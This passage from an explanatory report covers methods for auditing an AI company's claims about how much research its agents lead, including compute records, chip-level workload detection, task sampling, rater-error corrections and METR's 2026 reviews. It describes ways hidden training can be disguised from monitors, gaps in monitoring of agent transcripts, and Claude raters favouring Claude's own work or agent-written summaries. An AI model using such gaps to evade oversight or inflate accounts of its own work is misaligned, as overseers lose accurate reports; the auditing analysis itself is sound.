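| Effective speed of one accelerator | 10¹⁴ operations a second | Assumed: about a tenth of an H100's peak |

Together the agents would need 30,000 × 50 × 4 × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 6,000 accelerators could supply this. This is an upper bound on the chips needed for writing, because it assumes that no agent ever stops. If the agents spent 80% of their time waiting for human input, as Business Today reports, they would need only 1,200.

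The calculation leaves out the files, test results and earlier messages of its own that an agent reads, which could raise the requirement well above the bound. Suppose an agent reads four new tokens for every one it writes, and the chips process input four times as efficiently as output. Reading then takes another 6,000 accelerators, for a total of 12,000, or 2,400 after allowing for the waiting. These totals also assume that the system caches text it has already processed. Without caching, an agent 100,000 tokens into a session would have to process all of them again at every step. An auditor with access to the logs should therefore replace these assumptions with actual counts of tokens written, read and retrieved from the cache.

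The company's total bill is too large to be a useful check on the agent count. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, 6,000 accelerators would cost about $9 million for August. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or nearly $1 billion a month. The agents' writing would be less than 1% of that. Because a false claim about the agents could easily go unnoticed in the total, the auditor needs the accelerator-hours for internal inference alone.

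### What a mismatch would mean

On the same assumptions, one accelerator produces 250 tokens a second, enough for five agents writing continuously. If the scheduler had assigned only 100 accelerators to internal inference, 30,000 agents would average less than one token a second each. The claim that 30,000 were "running" might still be true if the company counts idle sessions. But those agents could not have done the work of 30,000 active agents unless they used a much smaller model or ran on chips outside the records.

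Trends are also worth testing. Anthropic's prospectus reports that the value of its internal use rose more than 250-fold from January to September. If its hours for internal inference rose only 20-fold over the same period, the auditor would look for an explanation, such as more efficient chips or cached text that the company had valued at full price.

A mismatch in the other direction may reveal work that the company didn't report. In the invented laboratory, 600,000 unexplained hours equal 833 accelerators running all month, enough for more than 4,000 agents writing nonstop. Those hours are only 4% of the laboratory's capacity, but half as many as it recorded for internal inference. The auditor would have to find out whether the chips ran agents or something else, such as customer traffic recorded in the wrong category.

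Even a perfect match between reported AI use and compute records can't show who led the work. Suppose two agents each use 40 accelerator-hours. One follows an engineer's plan and finds a cheaper way to train the next model, while the other makes its own plan and produces nothing anyone uses. Their compute records could be identical. The first task might belong at AL3 and the second at AL4, even though the first was far more valuable.

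### Anthropic's sample week in July

Anthropic published its own compute figures alongside its automation index. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, such as evaluations and research into how models behave. The share was 12% for research driven by AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) says the figures cover 13 to 20 July.

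Anthropic's figures here do not include the share of research compute that agents used, but two percentages limit it. The 12% is the share of agents' research compute that went to safety, and the 6% is the share of all research compute that did. If agents used a share *a* of all research compute, their safety work used 0.12*a* of the total. That can't be more than 6%, so *a* can be at most about half, or 57% if both percentages were rounded as favourably as possible. If 5% of the compute that agents did not use went to safety, *a* would be about 14%. Neither result contradicts the finding that Claude collaborates on more than 90% of the work, because that figure does not measure compute.

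The percentages also depend on how Anthropic sorts its projects. Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and that the company therefore called its figures conservative. Dean and Larsen would count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 research hours go to projects that mainly serve safety, but 20 of those hours also make models somewhat more capable. The safety share would be 6% under Anthropic's rule, if that rule follows a project's main effect, and 4% under Dean and Larsen's.

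Infobae also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training large models. A low share of compute therefore doesn't prove that few people or agents work on safety. One week's share can also be misleading, because a large training run may start or stop at any time. If safety work uses 60 units of compute a week and all research uses 1,000, the share is 6%. The same safety work would be 10% in a week without a large run, when all research used 600 units, and 4% in a week when two runs overlapped and all research used 1,500.

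Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason to choose the week of 13 to 20 July, but an auditor should ask for every week in the quarter. If that is too much work, the auditor can choose several weeks at random after the quarter ends. The auditor also needs the exact start and end times, because 13 to 20 July covers eight days if both dates count in full.

### Metrics 12 and 13

Two of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would turn this accounting into regular statistics. Metric 12 is how computing power is divided among research activities, which automation could shift towards internal inference. Metric 13 is the share of research spending that goes to compute, and this share could rise as agents replace labour.

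The paper describes both as relatively straightforward for companies to track, although someone still has to develop systems to classify the compute for Metric 12. In the invented laboratory, internal inference accounts for 1.2 million of the 10.2 million hours spent on research, or about 12%. If it doubled and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 21%. If the laboratory also doubled its training of new models, the share would be only 14%, even though agents would be using twice as much compute. The company should therefore publish the hours as well as the shares. More research compute can also speed up progress by itself, as Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) argues.

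Metric 13 is sensitive to prices. A company that spends $800 million on research compute and $200 million on research staff has a compute share of 80%. If the price of the same chips halves, the share falls to 67%, even though the agents do the same amount of work. The auditor can correct for this by recalculating the share at the previous year's prices. The company also has to say whether staff costs include stock as well as salaries, since stock can be a large part of an AI researcher's pay.

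Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could start to estimate Metric 12 from public sources. Anthropic's prospectus, one such source, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware subtracted that $2.38 billion and at most $640 million for free access to Claude, leaving an estimated $5.93 billion. But the prospectus describes compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how Anthropic divides it, so an outsider can't separate the compute used by agents from the compute used for training runs.

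### Tests of what a chip was running

A scheduler log could label a training run as customer traffic, so researchers have tried to identify workloads from physical measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's parameters.

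That result comes from one chip in an experiment. If the same 3% error applied to the invented laboratory's 14.4 million hours, 432,000 hours would be misclassified, more than a third as many as the laboratory spent on internal inference. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but an auditor couldn't count on that. The 97% figure is also for ordinary programs, and Gargiulo and Kulp separately recorded 680 traces in which they tried to disguise training as inference.

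Software readings from the chips would be cheaper to collect than measurements from a probe on each one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests this approach on 93 training programs, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference programs and 19 that did no machine learning. It compares its method with WAVE, an earlier one that identified inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy but added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. At that rate, a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours, which rules out using WAVE throughout a working data centre.

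*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes ways to check an operator's claims about what it is running. One detector learns from labelled examples of training. Another learns to recognise the declared work and flags anything that doesn't fit, so it needs no examples of cheating. This would suit an auditor who has been told that a group of chips runs only coding agents. However, the experiments used one chip and one probe, and a real cluster may run dozens of programs that all count as declared work.

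A meter for a whole building is much easier to fool. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules on five simulated non-training loads, including inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and all five scored as training. One of the two training loads scored as low as 0.47, while the bursts scored 1.00. The paper also describes a decoy that carries out every step of training, including the optimiser update, and then discards the result, so even a probe on the chip would record the power pattern of real training.

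A more basic limitation for AI-use figures is that these methods can distinguish training from inference, but not a customer's chatbot from a research agent, since both run inference. The physical measurements can show that a cluster was not training a hidden model, but the auditor still needs the company's logs of accounts and keys to find out whose requests it was answering.

### Proposals for regular disclosure

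Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors verify the reports. He wants to make a slowdown enforceable, since a company could otherwise obey a limit on the chips that others can see and break it on chips that nobody monitors. An auditor checking an AI-use figure could likewise miss agents running on a cluster that the company didn't list.

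Dean and Larsen propose that the company log every workload with its owner, chip type and hours, then publish totals, perhaps every two weeks. The report would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

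That 6% is the authors' estimate for a system nobody has built yet. In their blog post introducing the proposal, they write that they published it quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. Even if the estimate is right, a 6% error may be too large for checking agent work. If it means 6% of all compute, the error in the invented laboratory would be 864,000 hours, or 72% of its internal inference.

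A rule designed to slow AI development can also leave out work that matters to an AI-use figure. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, treat activities that need very little compute as negligible, but an agent may need less than one accelerator-hour to choose the next experiment. An auditor who borrows the disclosure system should therefore set a separate, much smaller error limit for internal inference and keep even the shortest agent runs in the list they sample from.

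## Sampling the work and testing the model that rates it

An auditor with time to trace a few hundred tasks needs a sample that represents the thousands behind a published figure. Anthropic's 26% also depends on a Claude model that assigned every task a level. The auditor therefore needs to estimate how much error could come from the choice of sample and how much from the model's ratings.

### Building the list of tasks

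The sampling frame is the list of work items from which the auditor draws the sample. International Standard on Auditing 530, which covers sampling in audits of company accounts, requires every item to have a chance of selection. A list taken from the agent platform alone would not meet this requirement because it would omit experiments that people ran by hand. The auditor should combine agent runs with pull requests, project tickets, compute jobs and experiment proposals.

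The same task will then appear several times. A bug fix might have a ticket, a pull request and two agent runs, which would make it four times as likely to be selected as a task with one record. The auditor can merge records that share a ticket number or commit hash. If duplicates remain, the auditor can weight each selected task by one divided by its number of records.

To find work that left no record, the auditor can use the payroll, which lists everyone on the research staff, to pick 200 combinations of a person and a working day at random, then ask each person what they did that day. If they name 250 tasks and 225 are on the task list, the list is missing roughly a tenth of the work. A task that took ten days is ten times as likely to come up as a one-day task, so the auditor has to give it a tenth of the weight.

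### Drawing the sample

The company should freeze the list of tasks and send the auditor a hash of it before anyone knows which tasks the auditor will pick. A program then selects the tasks using a seed, the number that determines its random choices. If the company knew the seed in advance, it could arrange the list so that the program selected the best-documented tasks.

The auditor could cheat too, by trying seeds until one gave a convenient sample. To prevent this, the two sides can agree that the seed will be a public number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of next Friday's lottery. Anyone with the list can then rerun the program and get the same sample.

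A random sample may include very few long or poorly recorded tasks, so the auditor can divide the task list into groups, called strata, and sample some groups more heavily than others. Here is an example with 600 sampled tasks.

| Group | Tasks on the list | Tasks sampled | AI-led tasks in the sample | Estimated AI-led tasks on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and well recorded | 12,000 | 300 | 92 | 3,680 |
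| Long | 2,000 | 180 | 18 | 200 |
| Poorly recorded | 1,000 | 120 | 3 | 25 |
| All | 15,000 | 600 | 113 | 3,905 |

AI led an estimated 3,905 of the 15,000 tasks, or 26%, when each group in the sample is scaled up to its real size. The unscaled figure is lower, at 113 of the 600 sampled tasks, or 19%, because the sample overrepresents long and poorly recorded tasks.

Oversampling makes some results more precise and others less. Compared with sampling each group in proportion to its size, it raises the margin of error for AI's share of tasks in this example from 3.4 percentage points to about 4.2. But if the short tasks take 2 hours each, the long ones 40 and the poorly recorded ones 8, AI's share of hours is about 14%, and oversampling reduces the margin of error for that share from 4.8 points to 3.3. An auditor who plans to report both shares has to decide which needs to be more precise.

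Teams can also serve as strata. A planning team with 1% of the tasks would contribute only about six to a random sample of 600, too few to learn anything useful about that team. Sampling thirty of its tasks would give a rough idea.

The sample may include tasks whose records the auditor can't examine. Under Standard 530, financial auditors must count such an item as an error if they can't test it in another suitable way. Replacing these tasks with ones that are easier to examine would bias the sample towards well-documented work.

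### The precision of a sample of 600

For a simple random sample of *n* tasks with a share *p* led by AI, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 600 tasks and a share of 26%, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points either way. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the share for the full list.

The formula assumes that each task is a fresh piece of evidence, but tasks from one project tend to be alike. If a team has built a good agent for cleaning data, AI may lead nearly all the tasks in its project. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which for groups of equal size is:

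1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of tasks sampled from each project, and ρ measures how similar tasks in the same project are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With 11 tasks from each project and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 3. The 600 tasks then provide only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the margin rises to about 6 points.

Sampling more projects is the remedy that takes the least effort. Taking three tasks from each of 200 projects also gives a sample of 600 tasks, but the design effect is only 1.4 and the margin of error about 4.2 points. Learning about more projects takes the auditor time, but reading an eleventh task from the same project adds little information.

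Very precise results take a lot of work. A margin of 2 points requires about 1,850 independent tasks, or more than 5,500 with a design effect of 3. At an hour per task, the larger sample would occupy one person for nearly three years.

Small changes between periods are even harder to confirm, because both figures have a margin of error. If AI's share is 26% in a sample of 600 one quarter and 30% in an independent sample of 600 the next, the 4-point difference has a margin of about 5 points, so the auditor couldn't say that the share had risen. Using the same projects in both quarters would usually narrow the margin. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% is far too large for sampling error to explain.

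Anthropic's own figure also has a small sampling error. A random sample of 15,000 tasks has a margin of error of 0.7 points, or 1.2 with a design effect of 3. Rating errors are a more serious concern, because a larger sample would not correct for a model that consistently rates AL3 work as AL4.

### Correcting for the rater's mistakes

Two numbers describe how well a rater recognises AL4 work. Its sensitivity is the share of true AL4 tasks that it places at AL4. Its specificity is the share of all other tasks that it keeps out of AL4. Tasks that it wrongly places at AL4 are false positives.

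The auditor can apply the same correction as for a classifier that detects AI-written code. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI models that grade answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation, which starts from the two ways a task can receive an AL4 rating. Either it is at AL4 and the rater recognises it, or it isn't and the rater makes a mistake:

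observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the earlier formula, written with sensitivity and specificity:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Press accounts of the index give no figures for the Claude rater's sensitivity or specificity. The table assumes a sensitivity of 0.85 and shows what an observed 26% would mean per 1,000 tasks.

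| Specificity | Correct AL4 ratings | False positives | True AL4 tasks | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 223 | 37 | 263 | 26% |
| 0.90 | 181 | 79 | 213 | 21% |
| 0.80 | 78 | 182 | 92 | 9% |

The specificity matters so much because most tasks are below AL4, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. At a specificity of 0.74, the whole 26% could be false positives.

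In the top row, the published figure is right only because two kinds of error happen to cancel. The rater misses 39 AL4 tasks and wrongly adds 37 others. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect rater overstates low shares and understates high ones, with a crossover at:

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the crossover is at 25%, very close to Anthropic's figure. With a specificity of 0.90, it is at 40%, and the uncorrected index would also understate growth. A true rise from 20% to 80% would appear as 25% to 70%.

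The correction becomes unreliable if the rater is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the formula's denominator, which shrinks towards zero as the rater approaches random guessing. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share changes the corrected share by five percentage points. An auditor who finds a rater this poor should discard its ratings.

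### February's figure as a test of the rater

Anthropic reported that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, which provides some evidence about the rater's specificity. That figure included any false positives, so the rater must have wrongly rated no more than about 1% of tasks as led by Claude, provided that Anthropic used the same rater and rules and didn't correct the result. If the same false-positive rate applied in August and sensitivity was 0.85, the true share would be almost 30%, higher than the published 26%.

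But the false-positive rate depends on the mix of tasks being rated. Hardly any rater would place an AL1 task, such as looking up one command, at AL4. A task in which Claude wrote most of the code under close direction is much easier to misjudge. Such tasks were much more common by August, when more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* describes the same 90% as work with some degree of AI involvement, which is a much weaker claim, so an auditor should check the wording against the data.

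Suppose the rater always wrongly promotes 12% of AL3 tasks and 0.1% of tasks at lower levels, and recognises 85% of true AL4 tasks. For every 1,000 tasks, it could produce these results:

| Month | True AL4 tasks | True AL3 tasks | Lower levels | Tasks rated AL4 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0 | 50 | 950 | 7 | 0.7% |
| August | 208 | 692 | 100 | 260 | 10.5% |

The rater handles each kind of task the same way in both months, yet its overall false-positive rate rises 15-fold. The published share would rise from 0.7% to 26%, while the true share rises from zero to about 21%.

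This explanation works only if few tasks were at AL3 in February. If half had been, a rater that promoted 12% of them would have put at least 6% of all tasks at AL4. To stay under 1%, it could have promoted no more than 2% of AL3 tasks, which would put August's true share at about 29%. The auditor should therefore ask Anthropic what share of tasks was at AL3 in February. A high share would be good evidence that the rater can tell AL3 from AL4.

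It wouldn't be conclusive, because August's AL3 tasks may have been closer to the boundary than February's. The records may also have changed. As agents write more of the messages and summaries, more of what the rater reads is the agents' own description of their work. To test for this, the auditor can mix random samples of tasks from both months, remove the dates, model names and software versions that would reveal the month, and have both people and the current rater assign levels.

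### Comparing the rater with people

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires a calibration set, which is a set of tasks whose correct levels are known. Two people should rate each task in this set using the written guide and the full records, without seeing the model's rating or each other's. A third person can decide the cases where they disagree. None of the three should have worked on the task or have a bonus that depends on AI use.

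The percentage of tasks on which the two people agree can be misleading. If each places 26% of tasks at AL4 at random, they will still agree on whether a task is at AL4 about 62% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 88% of tasks, kappa is (0.88 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.7. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In a month when each person places only 1% of tasks at AL4, they would agree on 98% of tasks by chance, so 98% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.

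Persistent disagreement between careful people also limits how accurate any figure can be. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that a fixed procedure settles their differences, and treat the human rating as the truth. That assumption is weaker for AL3 and AL4 than for a question with a right answer. The auditor can show the effect of disagreement by publishing two results, one with all the disputed tasks counted as AL3 and one with them all counted as AL4. Suppose both people place 110 of 600 tasks at AL4 and disagree about another 36. AI's share is then 18% in the first result and 24% in the second. No statistical correction can settle which figure to use, but a clearer definition could bring them closer together.

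Human reviewers also have to check tasks that the model placed below AL4, or they would never find AI-led work that it had missed. Anthropic's monitoring of its agents has a similar limit. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the system reviewing agents' past activity flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. Reading those 50 can show how many were false alarms, but not whether the system failed to flag transcripts that it should have.

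A calibration set has to be fairly large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, for a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97. The study used those rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs.

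With only 94 examples, the true specificity could plausibly be between 0.91 and 0.99. If the specificity of Anthropic's rater were in that range and its sensitivity were 0.87, the true share behind the 26% could be between 22% and 29%, and rating more tasks would not narrow that range.

The study used a cluster bootstrap to include this uncertainty in its margins. It drew 82 papers at random from its own 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result with slightly different values for sensitivity and specificity. It did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the margin. An auditor could do the same with projects instead of papers, which would also account for the similarity of tasks within a project.

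It also assumed that the model was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs. February and August show why that assumption is risky for an AI-use figure. The auditor should calculate error rates separately for short and long tasks, and for teams that use agents in different ways.

### Combining AI and human ratings

Human ratings are more trustworthy but cost more, so an auditor might have 600 of them and 15,000 from the model. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It starts with the human result and uses the model's ratings to adjust for an unusual sample. In the version called PPI++, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives it, the estimate is:

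human share in the sample + λ × (model's share for all tasks − model's share in the sample)

Suppose people rate 21% of the 600 sampled tasks as AL4, while the model rates 24% of the same tasks and 26% of the full list as AL4. By the model's ratings, the sample contains slightly too few AI-led tasks, so the human share should go up. The increase is the two-point gap between the model's shares multiplied by a factor λ, whose best value depends on how closely the model's ratings follow the human ones. With a λ of 0.65, the estimate is 22.3%. If the model's ratings were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay close to 21%.

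The auditor can do slightly better by using the model's ratings to choose which tasks people read. They could draw 300 tasks at random from those the model placed at AL4 and 300 from those it placed lower, then shuffle them so that nobody knows which group a task came from. If people confirm 209 of the first 300 and find 13 AI-led tasks in the other 300, the true share is:

0.26 × 209/300 + 0.74 × 13/300 = 21.3%

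The next table compares four ways to use 600 human ratings. It assumes a true share of 21%, a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.90 and no clustering.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human ratings of a random sample, without the model | 3.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction of the model's ratings | 3.3 points |
| PPI++ | 2.3 points |
| 300 tasks that the model rated AL4 and 300 that it rated lower | 2.2 points |

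The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help here because its accuracy depends on the same 600 human ratings. Lee and colleagues find that it is more precise than human ratings alone in some conditions. They also show that it remains unbiased when the calibration set contains a different mix of tasks from the full list, while prediction-powered inference can go wrong in that case. An auditor could therefore apply the correction by reusing ratings from an earlier audit.

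The rater's error rates would still have to be the same as before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* makes a similar point about reusing one calibration for several models. Because work at an AI laboratory changes quickly, the auditor should draw a fresh random sample from each period's list. The 300-and-300 method then needs no assumption about the rater's performance in earlier months, and the company can check the arithmetic by hand.

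### Evidence that models favour their own work

Several studies have found that AI models give higher marks to their own answers than to those of other models, a tendency known as self-preference. It could affect Anthropic's index because a Claude model rated work by Claude.

Self-preference bias is difficult to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the example of a model that chooses its own answer over a much weaker model's every time and may be right every time. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, trusting a biased model as a judge because it is highly capable.

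An independent measure of quality can separate a model's bias towards its own answers from a real difference in quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that some models, including Claude-v2, appeared to score their own answers higher, but argues that such scores can't establish bias without accounting for quality, for example by using human scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each model's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of the same answers, and counts the difference as bias. An auditor can do the equivalent by comparing the levels Claude assigns with the levels humans assign to the same tasks.

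*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, used a panel of other models as its reference. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the panel did. The models also favoured answers from their own family by about the same amount, so using one Claude model to check another would probably not remove the bias.

In that study, models preferred their own answers even when they weren't told who wrote them, and showing the names reduced the effect by about 8%. Removing the scoring guide didn't weaken it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* combines this with earlier research on objective scoring guides and concludes that changing the guide is unlikely to control self-preference. A better definition of AL4 would help people agree on difficult cases, but it is unlikely to correct a model's bias.

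These studies had models choose the better answer, whereas Anthropic's rater rated how much of a task Claude led. A model could overrate Claude's prose without overstating Claude's part in a project. The risk of overstatement is probably greatest when the rater relies on an agent's own summary, because it may give more weight to an account in a familiar style than to an engineer's three-word message.

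The auditor can test this by giving the rater two versions of the same records, one that names Claude and one that names a rival model. Any consistent difference in the levels would come from the name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias a model's judgement in both directions. The auditor could also rewrite the agent's summary in plain, neutral language, without changing the facts, and check whether the ratings change. Even if they don't change in either test, the auditor still needs to compare them with human ratings, because the rater may be wrong for reasons unrelated to self-preference. The corrections described above work whatever causes the errors, as long as the human ratings are sound.

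A model from another developer can help find errors, although it might underrate a competitor's agent. It could also repeat Claude's mistakes. If an engineer's plan is missing from the records, both models will probably credit the agent with it. Suppose the two models agree on 13,500 of 15,000 tasks, and both wrongly place 5% of those at AL4. Those 675 tasks are enough to add 4.5 percentage points to AI's share, and an auditor who sent only the 1,500 disagreements to human reviewers would miss them. The human sample therefore has to include tasks on which the models agree.

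## Reaching an opinion: the 2026 reviews and a worked audit

Once human reviewers have corrected the rater's mistakes, the auditor has an estimate of AI's share of the work, with a margin of error, and must decide whether the published figure is close enough to that estimate. The nearest public examples of such a decision are METR's 2026 reviews at Anthropic, which cover related claims about how risky the company's models are and how fast they are improving.

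### The survey behind the February Risk Report

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. Its models already scored near the top on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show how close a new model was to a dangerous level. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff.

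METR found other faults in the survey besides the selective follow-up and the misreported respondent. The lowest available answer was "under 50%", so estimates of 2% and 49% would look the same in the results. The survey's title was leading, which could have influenced people before they read the question. The selective follow-up was more likely to reveal mistakes that overstated the model's abilities than mistakes that understated them.

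Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had said the model fell short, up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed (0.83¹⁶ is about 5%).

METR still agreed that the risk was low, because it had other evidence. It had measured the length of software tasks that Opus 4.6 and earlier Claude models could complete, and it had early results from MirrorCode, a coding test, as well as general experience of a model already in public use. An auditor could rarely find outside evidence to support a weak AI-use figure, because only Anthropic has the records of how its researchers worked in August.

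### The 1.9-fold acceleration

METR had much more evidence for the autumn assessment. Besides the code counts and surveys, Anthropic gave it historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods, the number of research staff, and who had contributed to which advances. METR also saw internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

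The result depends partly on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three recent unreleased models (code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4), which finished training between July and October. According to Mowshowitz, including the recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given in documentation for a Haiku model. An outsider testing only released models would have found less acceleration.

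Access to the scores did not make the measurement fully independent, because Anthropic supplied the scores and the index is Anthropic's own. METR received sample tasks and answers, which would let it check some of the scoring. A stricter audit would rerun a random selection of the benchmarks on the internal models.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than its benchmark result. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV reports that the team had some disagreements. The judgement covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result, and METR was less certain about broader work.

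The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. METR warns that its estimate could be too high because AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a normal pace in those years would have been 12 points a year instead of 10, a current pace of 19 would be only a 1.6-fold acceleration. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

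METR's staff had not expected a clear acceleration, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on adding computing power. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5.

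### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributes a majority of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in research. In the example with 10 and 19 points, AI would account for more than 4.5 of the nine extra points a year. METR does not give a more exact share in its main conclusions, but it says there that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express reports that AI's contribution has grown over time.

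METR reached this judgement partly because it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the models to improve faster. Interviews and staff surveys provided more direct evidence. Staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

Ruling out one cause of the acceleration is useful only if the auditor has considered the others. Tadepalli has argued that growth in research compute, the computing power used for experiments, explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding does not settle that question because it is about training compute, which is separate. Better ideas or more researchers could also have contributed.

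If some teams received a new internal model a month before others, an auditor with access to the company's records could run a more direct test by comparing the two groups' progress during that month. The comparison would be most convincing if the company had chosen the early teams at random, because it might otherwise have given the model first to the teams that use AI best.

### Staff reports of a 12-fold gain

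People using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews and was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR considers these reports consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but hard to interpret. It had good reason to be cautious about the average of 12, because people who enjoy using AI may be more likely to answer an informal poll, and a few extreme answers can dominate an average. If nine people report a fourfold gain and one reports an 84-fold gain, the average is 12.

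The question can also mean different things. METR (2026) separates "speed" from "value" in its own staff survey. Speed is how much faster people finish tasks, while value is how much more useful their work is to them, their team or their leaders. Speed can rise more than value when people take on extra tasks because AI makes them easy. In his July note for METR (2026), Kwa considers the possibility that AI makes people more than 20 times as fast at writing low-stakes code that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Someone who writes 20 times as much code, with each line worth a tenth as much, produces twice the value.

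Even an accurate report of 12 would not mean the company was progressing 12 times as fast. By the Amdahl calculation, speeding up 52% of a process 12-fold makes the whole process 1.9 times as fast. Nobody has shown that 52% is the right share for Anthropic, but the example shows how both figures could be true.

An auditor can therefore use staff surveys to find out where AI is helping and to notice large changes. Whoever runs the survey should question everyone on a list of research staff, or a random sample, and publish the median and the response rate. They should also ask about specific recent tasks, because people can remember those better than they can estimate what they would have achieved over several months without AI.

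### Anthropic's August Risk Report

Anthropic put the speedup below twofold in the public version of its August Risk Report, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. KSL quotes METR's assessment that this version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The private version was closer to METR's view. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

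Both descriptions are true of 1.97, but they give readers different impressions. "Less than two" is also hard to support, because a margin of error of even 0.1 would include values above two. The auditor should ask the company to publish the estimate and its uncertainty, not just which side of a threshold it falls on.

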